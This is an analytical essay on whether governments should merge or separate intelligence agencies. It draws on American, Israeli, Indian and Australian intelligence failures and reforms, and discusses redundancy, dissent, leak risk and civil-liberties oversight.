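Two Senate committees found in 2021 that neither the FBI nor the Department of Homeland Security had issued a threat assessment or bulletin warning of violence at the Capitol on January 6. The Capitol Police had three separate intelligence units. One of them wrote on January 3 that "Congress itself is the target on the 6th", but it later rated the chance of disorder as low in its daily reports, and its warnings did not reach most officers.

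The case involved some barriers, particularly inside the Capitol Police, but officials could see the danger without secret intelligence. They struggled to decide whether to take it seriously. According to a 2022 review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, some of the department's intelligence staff hesitated to report online threats because they had been criticized for their overreach during the Portland protests a few months earlier.

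### More joining, but not more mergers

Reviewers of all four failures asked for closer connection, mostly through shared data, common procedures and clearer leadership.

| Failure | Main reforms that reviewers recommended | Effect on integration |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner, 2009 | Search tools that cover many databases; a clear lead agency for threats to the United States; more exchanges of staff | Closer links, but separate CIA and NCTC analysis |
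| Fort Hood, 2009 | Stronger FBI headquarters control over field offices; better task forces; a national plan against radicalization | More coordination and central direction |
| Boston, 2013 | Clearer procedures for travel alerts; more sharing with local police | More sharing |
| January 6, 2021 | Better guidance on online threats; faster warnings; a single Capitol Police intelligence bureau | A merger, but only within one police force |

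The 2009 panel considered a merger most directly. Its members first saw the overlap between the CIA and the NCTC as healthy competition. They came to think that disputes over jurisdiction wasted scarce analysts' time, and discussed combining the two groups. They decided against it because the groups had different legal powers, access to data and jobs. Instead, the NCTC would lead on any threat that might reach the United States, and the CIA would lead on terrorism abroad. The panel also supported a new NCTC "pursuit group" to follow up fragmentary leads. Chambliss and Burr also wanted to keep the overlap, as long as one agency had final responsibility.

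The White House had said outright that the government did not need another reorganization, but it had an interest in saying so because it would have had to carry one out. Kean and Hamilton had recommended the NCTC, and Lieberman and Collins had written the Senate bill that led to it, so they also had reasons to prefer improving the system over questioning it. But even Chambliss and Burr, who criticized the NCTC's performance much more harshly, did not ask for a merger.

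Barriers between agencies seem to have mattered less in these four later cases than in 2001. They were the main problem in five of the 9/11 Commission's ten missed opportunities, but a major problem in only one of the later cases, Fort Hood. Four failures are too few to establish a trend, and inquiries into failures leave out warnings that passed smoothly between agencies. Still, these cases and the Zazi case together support the limited claim that integration made it easier for information to reach someone who could use it. Integration did much less to ensure that this person had the responsibility, time and willingness to act.

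Before the 2009 attack, the NCTC had been due to lose about 35 positions. After the attack, agencies nominated so many more people for the watchlists that the panel feared they were creating their own "signals-to-noise" problem, making real threats harder to pick out.

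## What is lost when separate agencies are joined?

The panel that reviewed the 2009 airliner attack considered merging the CIA's terrorism analysts with those at the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), but decided against it. Separation has advantages that are easy to overlook after an attack. Separate agencies can catch each other's mistakes and disagree openly. Separation also limits how much information one leaker or hacker can take, and how much power one official can gain from what the government knows.

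### Three watchers or one

Suppose three agencies independently watch for the same threats and each misses 20 percent of them. The share that all three miss is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 percent

Suppose the government replaces the three agencies with one merged agency that is much better than any of them and misses only 10 percent of threats. Threats would get through more than twelve times as often as before.

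The three agencies would also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly raises the alarm in 5 percent of harmless cases, the chance that at least one of them does so in a given case is:

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14, or about 14 percent

These figures favor separate agencies only when several watch the same thing (redundancy), not when each watches a different part (a partition). If each of three agencies watches a third of the threats and misses 20 percent of that third, together they miss 20 percent of all threats, and the merged agency would miss half as many. Much of the division between American agencies before 2001 was a partition. No other agency was listening to the calls that the NSA left to the FBI, so joining the two would have removed little backup. By 2004, however, several units were analyzing terrorism, and combining them could have removed real checks.

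Redundancy also depends on the agencies making different mistakes. Suppose half of each agency's misses are threats that none of the three has thought to look for, as was largely true of suicide hijackings in 2001. All three miss those threats, which are 10 percent of all threats. Even if their other misses are independent, the three together now miss about 10.1 percent, slightly more than the merged agency.

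The 9/11 Commission objected to duplicated analysis partly because every extra unit made more demands on "already hard-pressed" collectors such as the NSA. Relying on the same collectors also makes the units less independent than they appear, because they can interpret an intercept differently but will all miss a message that the NSA did not collect.

### How many agencies should have to agree?

In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985) studied a more general version of this problem, in which two fallible people judge proposed projects. In what they called a polyarchy, either person can approve a project alone, while in a hierarchy both must approve it. The polyarchy accepts more bad projects and the hierarchy rejects more good ones, so the better arrangement depends on which mistake does more harm.

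The same reasoning applies to warnings, with "acting on a threat" in place of "approving a project". The table uses the error rates from the example above, on the assumption that the three agencies err independently and that the merged agency raises false alarms as often as each of the three did individually.

| Who must raise the alarm before the government acts | Real threats missed | Harmless cases acted on |
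|---|---|---|
| Any one of three agencies | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| At least two of the three | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.01% |
| One merged agency | 10% | 5% |

If two of the three agencies must agree, they miss about as many threats as the merged agency but act on only a seventh as many harmless cases. Separate agencies therefore let a government choose between catching more threats and bothering fewer innocent people.

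Sah and Stiglitz also derived a rule for what two judges should do when they disagree. In terms of warnings, the government should act on a single agency's alarm if:

a × B × p(1 − p) > (1 − a) × C × q(1 − q)

Here a is the share of cases that are real threats, B is the benefit of acting on a real threat, and C is the cost of acting on a harmless case. Each agency raises the alarm with probability p if the threat is real and q if it is not. Suppose p is 80 percent, q is 5 percent and one case in every 1,000 is a real threat. If one agency raises the alarm and a second, independent agency does not, acting is worthwhile only if the benefit is at least about 300 times the cost. Interviewing a possible bomber easily meets that standard, but imprisoning him for months might not. A government could reasonably let any one agency start an inquiry but require others to agree before it does something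 drastic.

In theory, enough layers of fallible judges can produce almost perfect decisions. But costs rise quickly as an organization adds layers, and each new layer improves decisions less. Sah (1991) notes that a similar theorem about building reliable machines from unreliable parts requires an infinite number of parts, which to an economist means an infinite cost.

A merged agency could set up rival teams of its own, but they would stay independent only if the boss firmly committed not to interfere. Sah and Stiglitz argue that a boss with the right to intervene also has an obligation to do so when circumstances call for it. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) would find it hard to make this commitment because he must also cut unnecessary duplication.

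Their model also shows a risk in letting one person choose everyone's successors. Leaders under a single boss are more likely to end up all competent or all incompetent, while separate units more often have a mix. If average performance is the same, a cautious society should prefer the mix. In 2026 the DNI's office had three leaders and lost much of its staff, but the CIA, the NSA and the FBI still had their own directors.

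### Competition among spies

Judge Richard Posner criticized the 9/11 Commission for centralizing intelligence too much. *U.S. Intelligence Organization and Policy*, a 2008 review of three of his books, explains that he considered overlapping agencies a safety mechanism because they develop different sources and interpret the same evidence differently. He compared centralized intelligence to a planned economy. The economist Friedrich Hayek had argued that planners fail because the knowledge they need is scattered among many people, and nobody can gather it all in time.

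Market prices combine what many buyers and sellers know. Intelligence agencies have no equivalent, according to the review, so somebody must bring their views together. Posner proposed a coordinator, rather than the "quarterback" the Commission had looked for, to make sure that the agencies exchange information and argue with each other.

Competition may also do less for agencies than for companies, since an agency can be wrong for years and still receive its budget. A National Academies volume on intelligence analysis points out that competition helps guard against groupthink but has less force when agencies never fear closure.

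*The Architecture of Smart Intelligence*, by the legal scholar O'Connell (2006), considers the structure of both the intelligence agencies and the congressional committees that oversee them. Overlap has similar advantages and drawbacks in both. A second committee may notice an abuse that the first ignored, but each may also leave the tedious work to the other.

It is unclear how much redundancy the 2004 reform removed in practice. In *Uncertain Shield*, a review of Posner in the CIA's journal, Moskowitz (2006) replied that the intelligence community had become less centralized since the reform. The Pentagon was expanding its own spying, and the new director had taken over leadership of the community but did not directly control the CIA. If Moskowitz was right, Posner's argument applies better to the centralization the Commission wanted than to what Congress created.

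### The aluminum tubes

The October 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq shows both the value of dissent and how easily officials can ignore it. The estimate concluded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program and could assemble a bomb by the end of the decade, according to the *Case Study* in the 2005 report of the WMD Commission, a presidential panel on weapons intelligence.

The evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program included its attempt to buy thousands of strong aluminum tubes. The CIA and most other agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, whose laboratories employed centrifuge experts, thought they were probably for artillery rockets, but it still believed on other evidence that the program had restarted. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed about the tubes and doubted that the program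 had restarted. Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was developing small drones mainly to spread biological weapons.

Inspectors concluded after the invasion that the tubes were for rockets and that Iraq had no active nuclear weapons program. The dissenters on the tubes included the people who knew the technology best, and they did not work for the CIA. In a fully merged agency, they would have had the same boss as the analysts they disagreed with. They might have persuaded that boss, but they might also have lost the argument without leaving a written objection for others to find.

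Merging the agencies could also make dissent riskier for analysts. Posner observed that an analyst who joins a mistaken consensus shares the blame, while one who dissents and turns out to be wrong is blamed alone. When there are several agencies, analysts who offend their superiors can look for work at another one. In a single agency, those superiors have much more influence over their careers.

Still, having separate agencies did not prevent the mistake. The dissents appeared in the estimate, but its main conclusions followed the majority. The Vindicator's *INTELLIGENCE Report*, a 2005 news story, says that President Bush and other top officials sometimes overlooked the divisions among agencies. Asked in an interview about the State and Energy departments' objections to the tubes claim, Condoleezza Rice, by then secretary of state, replied that the administration had given the public "the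 best estimate of the intelligence community" (quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, 2005). A joint estimate makes it easier for leaders to present a disputed conclusion as one that all the agencies share.

The WMD Commission concluded that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraq's weapons. It blamed poor collection, serious errors in analysis, and a failure to explain how much of the analysis rested on assumptions. The American Conservative's *Incompetently or Dishonestly, Iraq Evidence Was Skewed* describes the commission's many examples of fruitless dissent, and an "echo chamber" in which plausible guesses became firm claims.

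The agencies agreed partly because they used the same source. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories relied mainly on "Curveball", an Iraqi defector in Germany who had invented his story.

In *Intelligence Failures*, Garicano and Posner (2005) used the economics of organizations to examine both September 11 and the Iraq error. One idea from that field is herding, in which people follow others' conclusions instead of their own evidence. An analyst with doubts about the tubes may reasonably assume that a dozen confident colleagues know something he doesn't. But if most of those colleagues reasoned the same way, their agreement is weak evidence.

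The two failures therefore call for different kinds of sharing. In 2001 the *Cole* investigators needed facts the CIA had, such as Mihdhar's visa. Before the Iraq war, analysts needed to know where the evidence came from and to form their own judgments before learning what others had concluded. Agencies can share evidence early and compare conclusions later without merging.

The WMD Commission nevertheless wanted to give the new DNI more power. *Unintelligent Design*, in The National Interest, observes that people who call for agencies to work together more closely often also warn against groupthink. When Congress was considering the reform, former secretary of state Henry Kissinger asked in *Better Intelligence Reform* whether too much centralization would increase the danger of intellectual conformity.

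The two aims can be compatible. According to *Collaboration*, a National Academies chapter on how analysts work together, analysis improves when people with different perspectives and expertise cooperate. But the centrifuge experts had explained their view to other agencies before the estimate. The majority needed to give more weight to their expertise, and more contact would not have guaranteed that.

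What to join also depends on the task. Truthout's *9/11 and Christmas 2009*, an opinion piece critical of the DNI, supports competition in analysis but calls for a single central watchlist. This distinction is sensible because a border officer needs one clear answer about a traveler, while a president deciding whether to go to war ought to see where the agencies disagree.

### What one person can take

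Sharing information gives more people the chance to leak it. Suppose ten agencies each have 1,000 employees and 10,000 secret documents. If they keep their files apart, one disloyal employee can take at most 10,000 documents. If everyone can read everything, that employee can take up to 100,000, and 10,000 people instead of 1,000 could leak any given document.

The clearest real example is the leak by Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq. In 2010 she gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents, including about 250,000 State Department cables. The department had put the cables in a database on a Pentagon network so that other parts of the government could use them. Without this arrangement, a junior soldier near Baghdad would have had little chance of copying reports from embassies around the world. Manning also leaked the Army's own reports on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.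 Sharing between departments matters less to that part of the leak, because an Army analyst could have expected to see many of those reports anyway. After the leak, the State Department cut the Pentagon network's access to its database.

Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 depended much less on sharing between agencies, and keeping the NSA further apart from the CIA or the FBI would not have stopped him. He was a contractor working for the NSA in Hawaii, and he gave journalists thousands of documents about surveillance, including the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. As a systems administrator, he could reach far more than an ordinary analyst. NSA officials later said that many of the documents were on an internal site where staff could read and discuss them. Sharing within the NSA helped him, and sharing between allies gave him access to British secrets as well.

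Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secret documents from several agencies in online chat groups in 2022 and 2023. Many of the documents concerned the war in Ukraine. He maintained computers at a base on Cape Cod, which gave him access to a top-secret network carrying reports from across the intelligence community. Wider sharing of intelligence between agencies made his leak much broader, but it was not the only cause. The Air Force's inspector general found that people in his unit knew he had looked at intelligence he did not need for his job, and that they did not fully report it.

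Pooled records also help hackers. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency, revealed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. American officials suspected China. The 2004 intelligence reform law had called for one agency to conduct security clearance investigations as far as practical, and by the time of the theft this office handled most of them. The CIA kept its personnel records elsewhere, and they were reportedly not stolen. It still reportedly withdrew some officers from Beijing, because China could compare the stolen State Department records with a list of embassy staff and might suspect that anyone missing from the records was a spy.

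Keeping agencies separate never prevented all leaks. Aldrich Ames did enormous damage with secrets from his own agency. A shared system can also be easier to protect than many small ones if one competent team records who opens what and blocks unusual downloads. After Manning's leak, the Pentagon stopped most computers on its secret network from copying files to removable devices. That restriction would not have stopped Teixeira, who typed out some of his material and later photographed printed pages. The best protection against a leak like his is to give fewer people access to documents they do not need, but this risks bringing back the failure to share information that preceded the September 11 attacks.

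### Who may see everything?

The 9/11 Commission recognized that the most serious disadvantage of the NCTC, which it had proposed, was "the reverse of its greatest virtue". Because fighting terrorism was so important, putting one body clearly in charge might "concentrate too much power in one place".

The Commission therefore wanted a law or executive order to define the center's authority. Agencies that objected to the center's plans could appeal to the president. The Commission also recalled the trouble that followed when White House staff, who were outside the usual oversight, took part in operations in the 1980s. In the Iran-Contra affair, they secretly arranged arms sales to Iran and used some of the proceeds to support rebels in Nicaragua.

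There is a case for concentrating some authority. In *Restructuring the Intelligence Community*, Lederman defended the Commission's proposals, arguing partly that a director with enough authority could be accountable for the whole community's performance. Congress can question one director more easily than fifteen agencies that blame each other. But that director is accountable only if Congress can find out what the director is doing and is willing to act.

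The Commission warned mostly about the power to direct other agencies, but the later dispute over the NCTC was about its power to collect their records. In 2012, after the attempted Christmas Day airliner bombing, the attorney general approved rules that let the center copy entire government databases and keep information about Americans with no known connection to terrorism for up to five years, instead of 180 days. Supporters argued that analysts often cannot tell at first which records matter. That is a reasonable lesson from the bombing attempt, but it also means keeping records on many people whom nobody suspects.

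Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Intelligence Gamble* (2005) notes that the 2004 law also created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to protect constitutional rights. The board later investigated the NSA's surveillance programs in detail. In January 2025, President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving it without enough members to take formal action. The agencies still had their shared data, but the board could do much less to oversee its use.

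Posner proposed to limit power by dividing it differently, with a domestic intelligence agency that was separate from the FBI and had no power to arrest anyone. Moskowitz mentions his comparison with West Germany, where a 1949 Allied directive required separate police and intelligence services because the Nazi SS had combined the two. Under such a division, an intelligence agency could still watch people improperly, but it would need to persuade someone else to arrest them.

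### From terrorism to "information silos"

Arguments for sharing information have since been applied well beyond terrorism. On March 20, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "information silos", whose stated aim was to find waste, fraud and abuse. It required agency heads to open all unclassified records and data, as far as the law allowed, to officials chosen by the president or the agencies. The order also called for "unfettered access" to data from state programs that receive federal money, including data in outside companies' databases. Agencies had 30 days to change or rescind guidance that hindered the sharing of unclassified information.

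The goal has practical merit. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) estimated that the federal government lost between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud. Comparing a list of people receiving benefits with a list of deaths is an obvious way to reduce it. But an official can check whether someone has died without seeing that person's medical history or tax return, so this purpose doesn't require access to all the records.

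The administration soon also used government records for immigration enforcement. In April 2025 the Treasury agreed to give taxpayers' addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), relying on an exception in the tax laws and not on the March order alone. The head of the tax agency resigned. ICE asked for information on more than a million people, and the tax agency gave it about 47,000 addresses that summer. In November 2025 a federal judge halted the program, finding that it probably violated the law protecting tax records.

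Disputes over health and pension records had mixed results. A group of states sued after federal health officials gave the Department of Homeland Security data on Medicaid patients. A judge first blocked the use of that data for immigration enforcement, then allowed ICE to use basic details such as addresses. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team, see Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. Two months later, the Social Security agency's chief data officer alleged that DOGE staff had copied records on more than 300 million people to an insecure cloud system. The agency replied that the data was safe.

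In these cases the main danger came from legitimate officials using information for a new purpose. People had given their addresses to pay taxes or get medical care, and immigration officers then wanted to use those addresses to find people to deport. Supporters can reasonably say that the government should be able to enforce its immigration laws with information it already has. But if immigrants fear that seeing a doctor or paying taxes will lead to deportation, some will avoid both. The original programs then work less well, and the government loses some of the information it wanted to share.

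In a June report, Georgetown Law (2026) proposed new safeguards, including a government information commission and an Office of Government Integrity. The office would oversee how agencies use government data and technical systems, and would detect and disclose misuse. It would give the public another check on overreach, but only if it had access to the records it needed and the president could not easily remove its leaders.

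## Do intelligence failures always lead to consolidation?

Intelligence failures do not always lead to consolidation. The United States centralized intelligence after Pearl Harbor and again after September 11, but Israel concluded from a surprise attack in 1973 that it should decentralize. In India, states blocked a joint center that the national government proposed after the Mumbai attacks of 2008. Governments often merge agencies despite the drawbacks, partly because merging has political advantages over other responses to a failure.

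### The appeal of a new office

Paul Pillar, a former senior intelligence analyst, argued in The National Interest that the post of Director of National Intelligence (DNI) owed more to public anguish than to any need for reform. Americans wanted to believe that someone had found the problem and fixed it. A new office was a visible change that Congress could make by passing a law, but no law could produce good judgment or place a spy in al-Qaeda's leadership.

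The plan was also ready to use, since earlier reviews had often recommended more centralization, according to a study published by the Belfer Center. Pillar points out that the proposal predated the attacks, so it could not have been a response to what investigators learned about them. An old plan can still address a weakness that a later attack exposes. But because the plan already existed, Congress could adopt it without first settling why the attacks had succeeded.

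Appointing a single leader also meets the demand for someone in charge. Perrow calls centralized control a "cultural script" that Congress follows most readily when it designs organizations. The simplest way to get a stronger leader in 2004 would have been to give the Director of Central Intelligence more power. Pillar thinks this was politically impossible because the director also ran the CIA, which the public wanted to punish. Congress therefore tried to centralize intelligence by dividing the director's job, already the most central one, into two positions.

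Reorganization can also spare officials some harder judgments, because it doesn't require blaming anyone in particular. Explaining why the CIA never sent the FBI its report on Mihdhar's visa meant asking what particular people had decided, and explaining why so few analysts worked on al-Qaeda meant asking presidents and members of Congress to defend their priorities. The political scientist Glenn Hastedt reached a similar conclusion about the DNI, whose creation he considered a triumph of domestic over international politics (Hastedt, in *9/11 Intelligence Reform*).

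Pillar spent much of his career at the CIA, which lost status in the reform, and he probably underrates organizational structure. He writes that formal organization has almost nothing to do with whether counterterrorism officers cooperate. But "Dwight", the FBI agent in the CIA's bin Laden unit, could not tell his own bureau about the visa without the CIA's permission.

Pillar's more original point is that one reorganization creates problems that seem to call for another. After 2004, for example, the DNI and the CIA fought over who should appoint intelligence representatives abroad. Pillar blamed the new law for making the division of powers unclear, but outsiders saw petty squabbling that justified stronger central control. He expected the next major failure to bring irresistible demands for another overhaul, which might even combine the agencies into a single service. So far the opposite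 has happened, with deep cuts to the DNI's office in 2025 and 2026.

### Why agencies rarely change without a shock

Despite the appeal of merging, Congress did not create a DNI until 2004. Amy Zegart explains why in *Spying Blind* (2007). All organizations find change difficult because leaders can't foresee what they will need, specialists don't see each other's work, and routines become harder to change as they age. Government agencies also don't face the threat of bankruptcy that forces companies to adapt.

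Politics also makes reform harder. Improving the CIA's personnel system doesn't win presidents elections, and serious intelligence reform means a fight with the Pentagon. Members of Congress gain little from working on intelligence reform, and those on the armed services committees may lose power. The agencies treat reform as a zero-sum contest for authority.

Zegart's count of earlier proposals shows how strong this resistance was. Between 1991 and 2001, a dozen major unclassified studies made 340 recommendations about the intelligence community. She finds in the book's first chapter, *An Organizational View of 9/11*, that the government successfully carried out only 35 of them before the attacks and took no action on 268.

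Three events in the summer of 2004 briefly weakened the opposition to reform. George Tenet, the intelligence community's main public defender, resigned. A Senate report on the false intelligence about Iraq made the subject an election issue, and the 9/11 Commission published its findings. From then until Congress passed the reform, the Commission and the victims' families received more national television news coverage than the war in Iraq. Even so, the Pentagon nearly defeated the reform. In October, General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote to the House Armed Services Committee to oppose giving the DNI strong budget powers. Similar letters had helped defeat reform bills in 1992 and 1996.

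Agencies may not always need a shock to reorganize, though the example Responsible Statecraft (2021) cites does not show that they do so in quiet times. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center brought together officers from different agencies without outside pressure, but the CIA created it after a series of terrorist attacks in 1985.

Zegart concluded that reformers should use such rare openings to make bold changes and "resist the urge to take the moderate course", according to the Wilson Center's *Book Launch--Spying Blind*. Her advice makes sense if another opening may not come for decades. But Pillar's account suggests that a frightened public and an election campaign leave people little patience for checking whether a bold plan would work.

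### Missed threats and overreach

These explanations suggest the hypothesis that integration is favored when agencies miss a threat, because people ask why nobody combined what the agencies knew, and separation is favored when agencies abuse or exceed their powers, because people ask why anyone had so much power.

The two pressures may not be equally strong. An attack happens on a particular day, and everyone learns of it at once. Abuses are usually secret and often affect scattered or unpopular people. The FBI's covert program against domestic organizations ran for 15 years. Even a government that responded to both kinds of failure might become more integrated over time, because it would hear about missed threats sooner than about abuses.

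The American evidence on overreach is mixed. The scandals of the 1970s led to new limits on domestic intelligence, but the Church Committee also wanted stronger central leadership. Zegart lists those scandals and the Iran-Contra affair among the episodes that led to major investigations but did not fundamentally change the intelligence community. In these cases, overreach led more to new rules and oversight than to restructuring. American evidence gives more support to the idea that missed threats lead to integration, but evidence from other countries supports that idea less well.

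### Israel after 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, October 6, 1973. Israel's military intelligence directorate, known as Aman, had considered war unlikely until that morning. At about 4:30 a.m. its director warned that the attack would begin at 6 p.m., but it began at about 2 p.m. Israel depended on reservists and had too little time to call them up in an orderly way.

The government appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. In its interim report, the Agranat Commission (1974) put much of the blame on a theory that Israelis called "the conception". According to this theory, Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, and Syria would not attack without Egypt. Aman received many warnings but explained them away. Its analysts thought the Egyptian army was holding an exercise and the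 Syrian army was preparing to defend itself.

Israel also had a foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, and a domestic one, the Shin Bet. But only Aman analyzed intelligence for the prime minister, the cabinet and the chief of staff, so they all received the same mistaken assessment.

The commission therefore wanted more centers of analysis. Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*, lists its four main structural recommendations:

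- The prime minister should have an intelligence adviser from outside the military.
- The Foreign Ministry should have a stronger research unit, responsible for political analysis.
- The Mossad should have its own analysts.
- Aman should concentrate on military questions.

The journalist Amir Oren points out that Israel decided its intelligence was too centralized, whereas Washington had decided after Pearl Harbor that its own was too scattered (Oren (2022), in *Whatever Happened to Alternative Views in Intelligence Analysis?*).

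The Agranat Commission wanted several bodies to assess the enemy, but it did not object to central authority in general. It complained that nobody had clearly defined the powers of the prime minister, the defense minister and the chief of staff, and it wanted clear responsibility for deciding what to do. As well as proposing reorganization, it held individuals responsible. It recommended removing the chief of staff and the director of military intelligence, though it found that the defense minister had acted reasonably on the advice he received.

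Like the plan for a DNI, these proposals predated the failure. In 1963 Yigael Yadin, a former chief of staff, and Ze'ev Sherf, a former cabinet secretary, recommended an intelligence adviser and a stronger research department at the Foreign Ministry. Yadin later served on the Agranat Commission, where Oren says he pushed his "pet project" again. A ready-made plan can therefore favor separation as easily as a merger.

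Israel carried out the plan only in part. The Foreign Ministry set up a research department, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*, and the Mossad gained its own analysts. Aman created a small unit to argue against its prevailing views but remained the main source of national assessments. According to Zvi Zamir, who had led the Mossad during the war and whose explanation Roll reports, Aman resisted the changes, and two senior ministers did not want Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin to gain so much authority over intelligence. Rabin did not think the matter worth a political fight.

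Oren doubts that the full plan would have worked much better. Politicians like clear answers, and an agency that fears another mistake may stop giving them. In 1974 Aman's new director presented Defense Minister Moshe Dayan with 18 possible Syrian moves. A list that long protects the analysts from being wrong, but it does little to help a minister decide whether to mobilize.

### Fifty years later

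On October 7, 2023, Hamas fighters from Gaza killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took more than 200 hostages. Israel again had strong warnings. It had obtained a Hamas plan for a large attack, which Israeli officers called "Jericho Wall". A sergeant in military intelligence warned that Hamas was practicing it, but a lieutenant colonel replied that this sounded "imaginary".

Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, compare the case with September 11. They argue that Israeli analysts had connected the pieces of intelligence, but political and military leaders were unwilling to see the connections. Those leaders believed Hamas wanted to govern Gaza quietly and would not risk a war. Hanauer and Connell also found that informal procedures limited how widely agencies shared reports, so better integration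 might have helped somewhat.

The attack also casts doubt on the remedy adopted after 1973. This time Aman shared responsibility for assessing Gaza with the Shin Bet, but both agencies and Israel's political leaders held much the same view of Hamas. Hanauer and Connell add that the Shin Bet and the Mossad produced little analysis of new threats from Gaza. Israel had some formal redundancy, but the other agencies gave it little protection against Aman's mistake.

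The inquiries into October 7 have not called for a merger so far. In 2025, a committee under the retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed the army's own investigations. According to Israel National News, it found that the army had enough high-quality intelligence to raise an alert, and it recommended preparing for surprise attacks and making early warning the intelligence directorate's top priority. These recommendations are weak evidence against merging the agencies, because the committee did not examine how the army worked with them. The directorate's own investigators urged more diversity of opinion. Yariv Inbar, a veteran of the directorate, complained in Ynetnews' *Examining the failures of Israel's intelligence on October 7* that investigators had reached the same conclusion after 1973.

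Others put more of the blame on politicians. *The absence of a national security concept* (State Comptroller of Israel, 2025) faulted Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu for failing to give the country an agreed security doctrine. The unofficial Civil Inquiry Committee (2024) criticized a policy of paying Hamas for quiet and said Netanyahu's control of key institutions had stifled dissent. It wanted the intelligence agencies to encourage critical thinking.

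Some proposals would integrate intelligence agencies more closely but make some analysis independent. Tamir (2026), in *Principles and Reforms for Israel's Intelligence Community*, wants a law to regulate the whole intelligence community and formal powers for the committee of agency heads, which now depends on goodwill. He would also create a body outside the military to analyze political and strategic questions. A former deputy foreign minister writing in The Jerusalem Post proposes an independent body that would have access to every agency's raw data and challenge the agencies' conclusions. He notes that Aman's internal critics worked for the director whose assessments they were meant to question, and relied mainly on finished reports.

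Israel has not yet held an official national inquiry. Netanyahu proposed one modeled on the American commission after September 11, but the opposition rejected it, according to Space War. They disagreed over who should choose the members. *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7* (Yonatan, 2026) reports that he wanted the coalition and the opposition to choose them. Under existing law, the president of the Supreme Court appoints the members of a state commission. On November 25, 2026, a newly elected parliament gave preliminary approval to a bill for a state commission by 65 votes to 50, according to The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026). The bill had to pass three more votes, and the commission would then have a year to publish an interim report.

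The choice of investigators could affect the structure Israel eventually adopts. Investigators who mainly blame Aman might recommend creating a rival to it, while those who mainly blame the prime minister might leave the agencies alone.

### India after Mumbai

In November 2008 ten gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, killed 166 people in Mumbai over nearly three days. India had separate agencies for foreign and domestic intelligence, and its constitution leaves policing to the states. A Multi-Agency Centre for sharing intelligence had existed since 2001. After the attack, officials concluded that the national and state governments needed to coordinate much better.

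Within weeks, Parliament created a National Investigation Agency, which could take over terrorism cases without a state's consent. An article on the South Asia Terrorism Portal quotes the Communist politician D. Raja's complaint that Parliament passed the law in "an atmosphere of panic", and argues that the national government had bullied the states into giving up some of their powers.

The home minister, P. Chidambaram, wanted to go further. According to Chari, he studied the American National Counterterrorism Center on a visit to the United States and then proposed an Indian version. It would have had more power than the original, which leaves operations to other agencies. HuffPost India's *The Controversial National Counter Terrorism Centre With Far-Reaching Powers* (2017) describes how the Indian center would have gathered intelligence, carried out operations and investigated attacks.

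The cabinet's security committee did not approve the center until January 2012, and by then the government had weakened the plan, according to *Fighting terrorism*. The government issued the order on February 3 without a new law. The center would be part of the Intelligence Bureau, India's domestic intelligence service, and its officers would be able to search and arrest people. Ten chief ministers, who lead state governments, wrote to object that the order intruded on the states' powers and that nobody had consulted them (Rajya Sabha (2012)).

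The center did not open on March 1 as planned. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh told the chief ministers that it would "supplement" the states' work and "not supplant" it, according to NDTV, but he failed to persuade them. Narendra Modi, then chief minister of Gujarat and one of the strongest opponents, called the order unconstitutional and demanded its withdrawal, according to narendramodi.in's *CM questions UPA Government’s motive behind creation of NCTC*.

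Party politics probably contributed to the opposition. None of the ten chief ministers belonged to Singh's Congress party, although one led a party in his national coalition. But the constitutional objection was also serious, because giving a secret intelligence service powers of arrest would have combined spying and policing in one agency. The states had no formal veto, but they controlled most of India's police, and a counterterrorism center could achieve little without their help.

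Modi became prime minister in 2014, and HuffPost India reported in 2017 that his government planned to revive the center through the Multi-Agency Centre. In 2025 the government opened an upgraded Multi-Agency Centre, where agencies share information but keep their separate commands, rather than the powerful body Chidambaram had wanted.

Delay alone does not explain why Chidambaram failed to establish the center. India approved the investigation agency while people were still frightened, and the order for the center came 38 months after the attack. But the American intelligence reform became law 39 months after September 11. In the United States, a national commission, the victims' families and a presidential election had revived public interest in the attacks. India held no comparable national inquiry, and opponents of the center governed many of the states whose police it needed.

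### Australia's Home Affairs department

Australia shows that consolidation can happen without a major failure. In July 2017 Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull announced a Home Affairs department, which opened that December. It combined the immigration department with other departments' work on national security, emergencies, transport security and cybersecurity policy. Its minister also became responsible for the border force, the federal police and, from 2018, the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the domestic intelligence service.

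Australia had suffered several small terrorist attacks in the preceding years, but nothing like September 11 or Mumbai. Turnbull argued that the threat was changing and that the agencies needed closer coordination. An independent review of the intelligence agencies, which he published the same day, had not recommended the department, and a 2008 government review had advised against a similar one. Some critics suspected that Turnbull wanted to satisfy Peter Dutton, a powerful conservative rival who became its first minister. Both motives are possible, and the timing does not show which mattered more.

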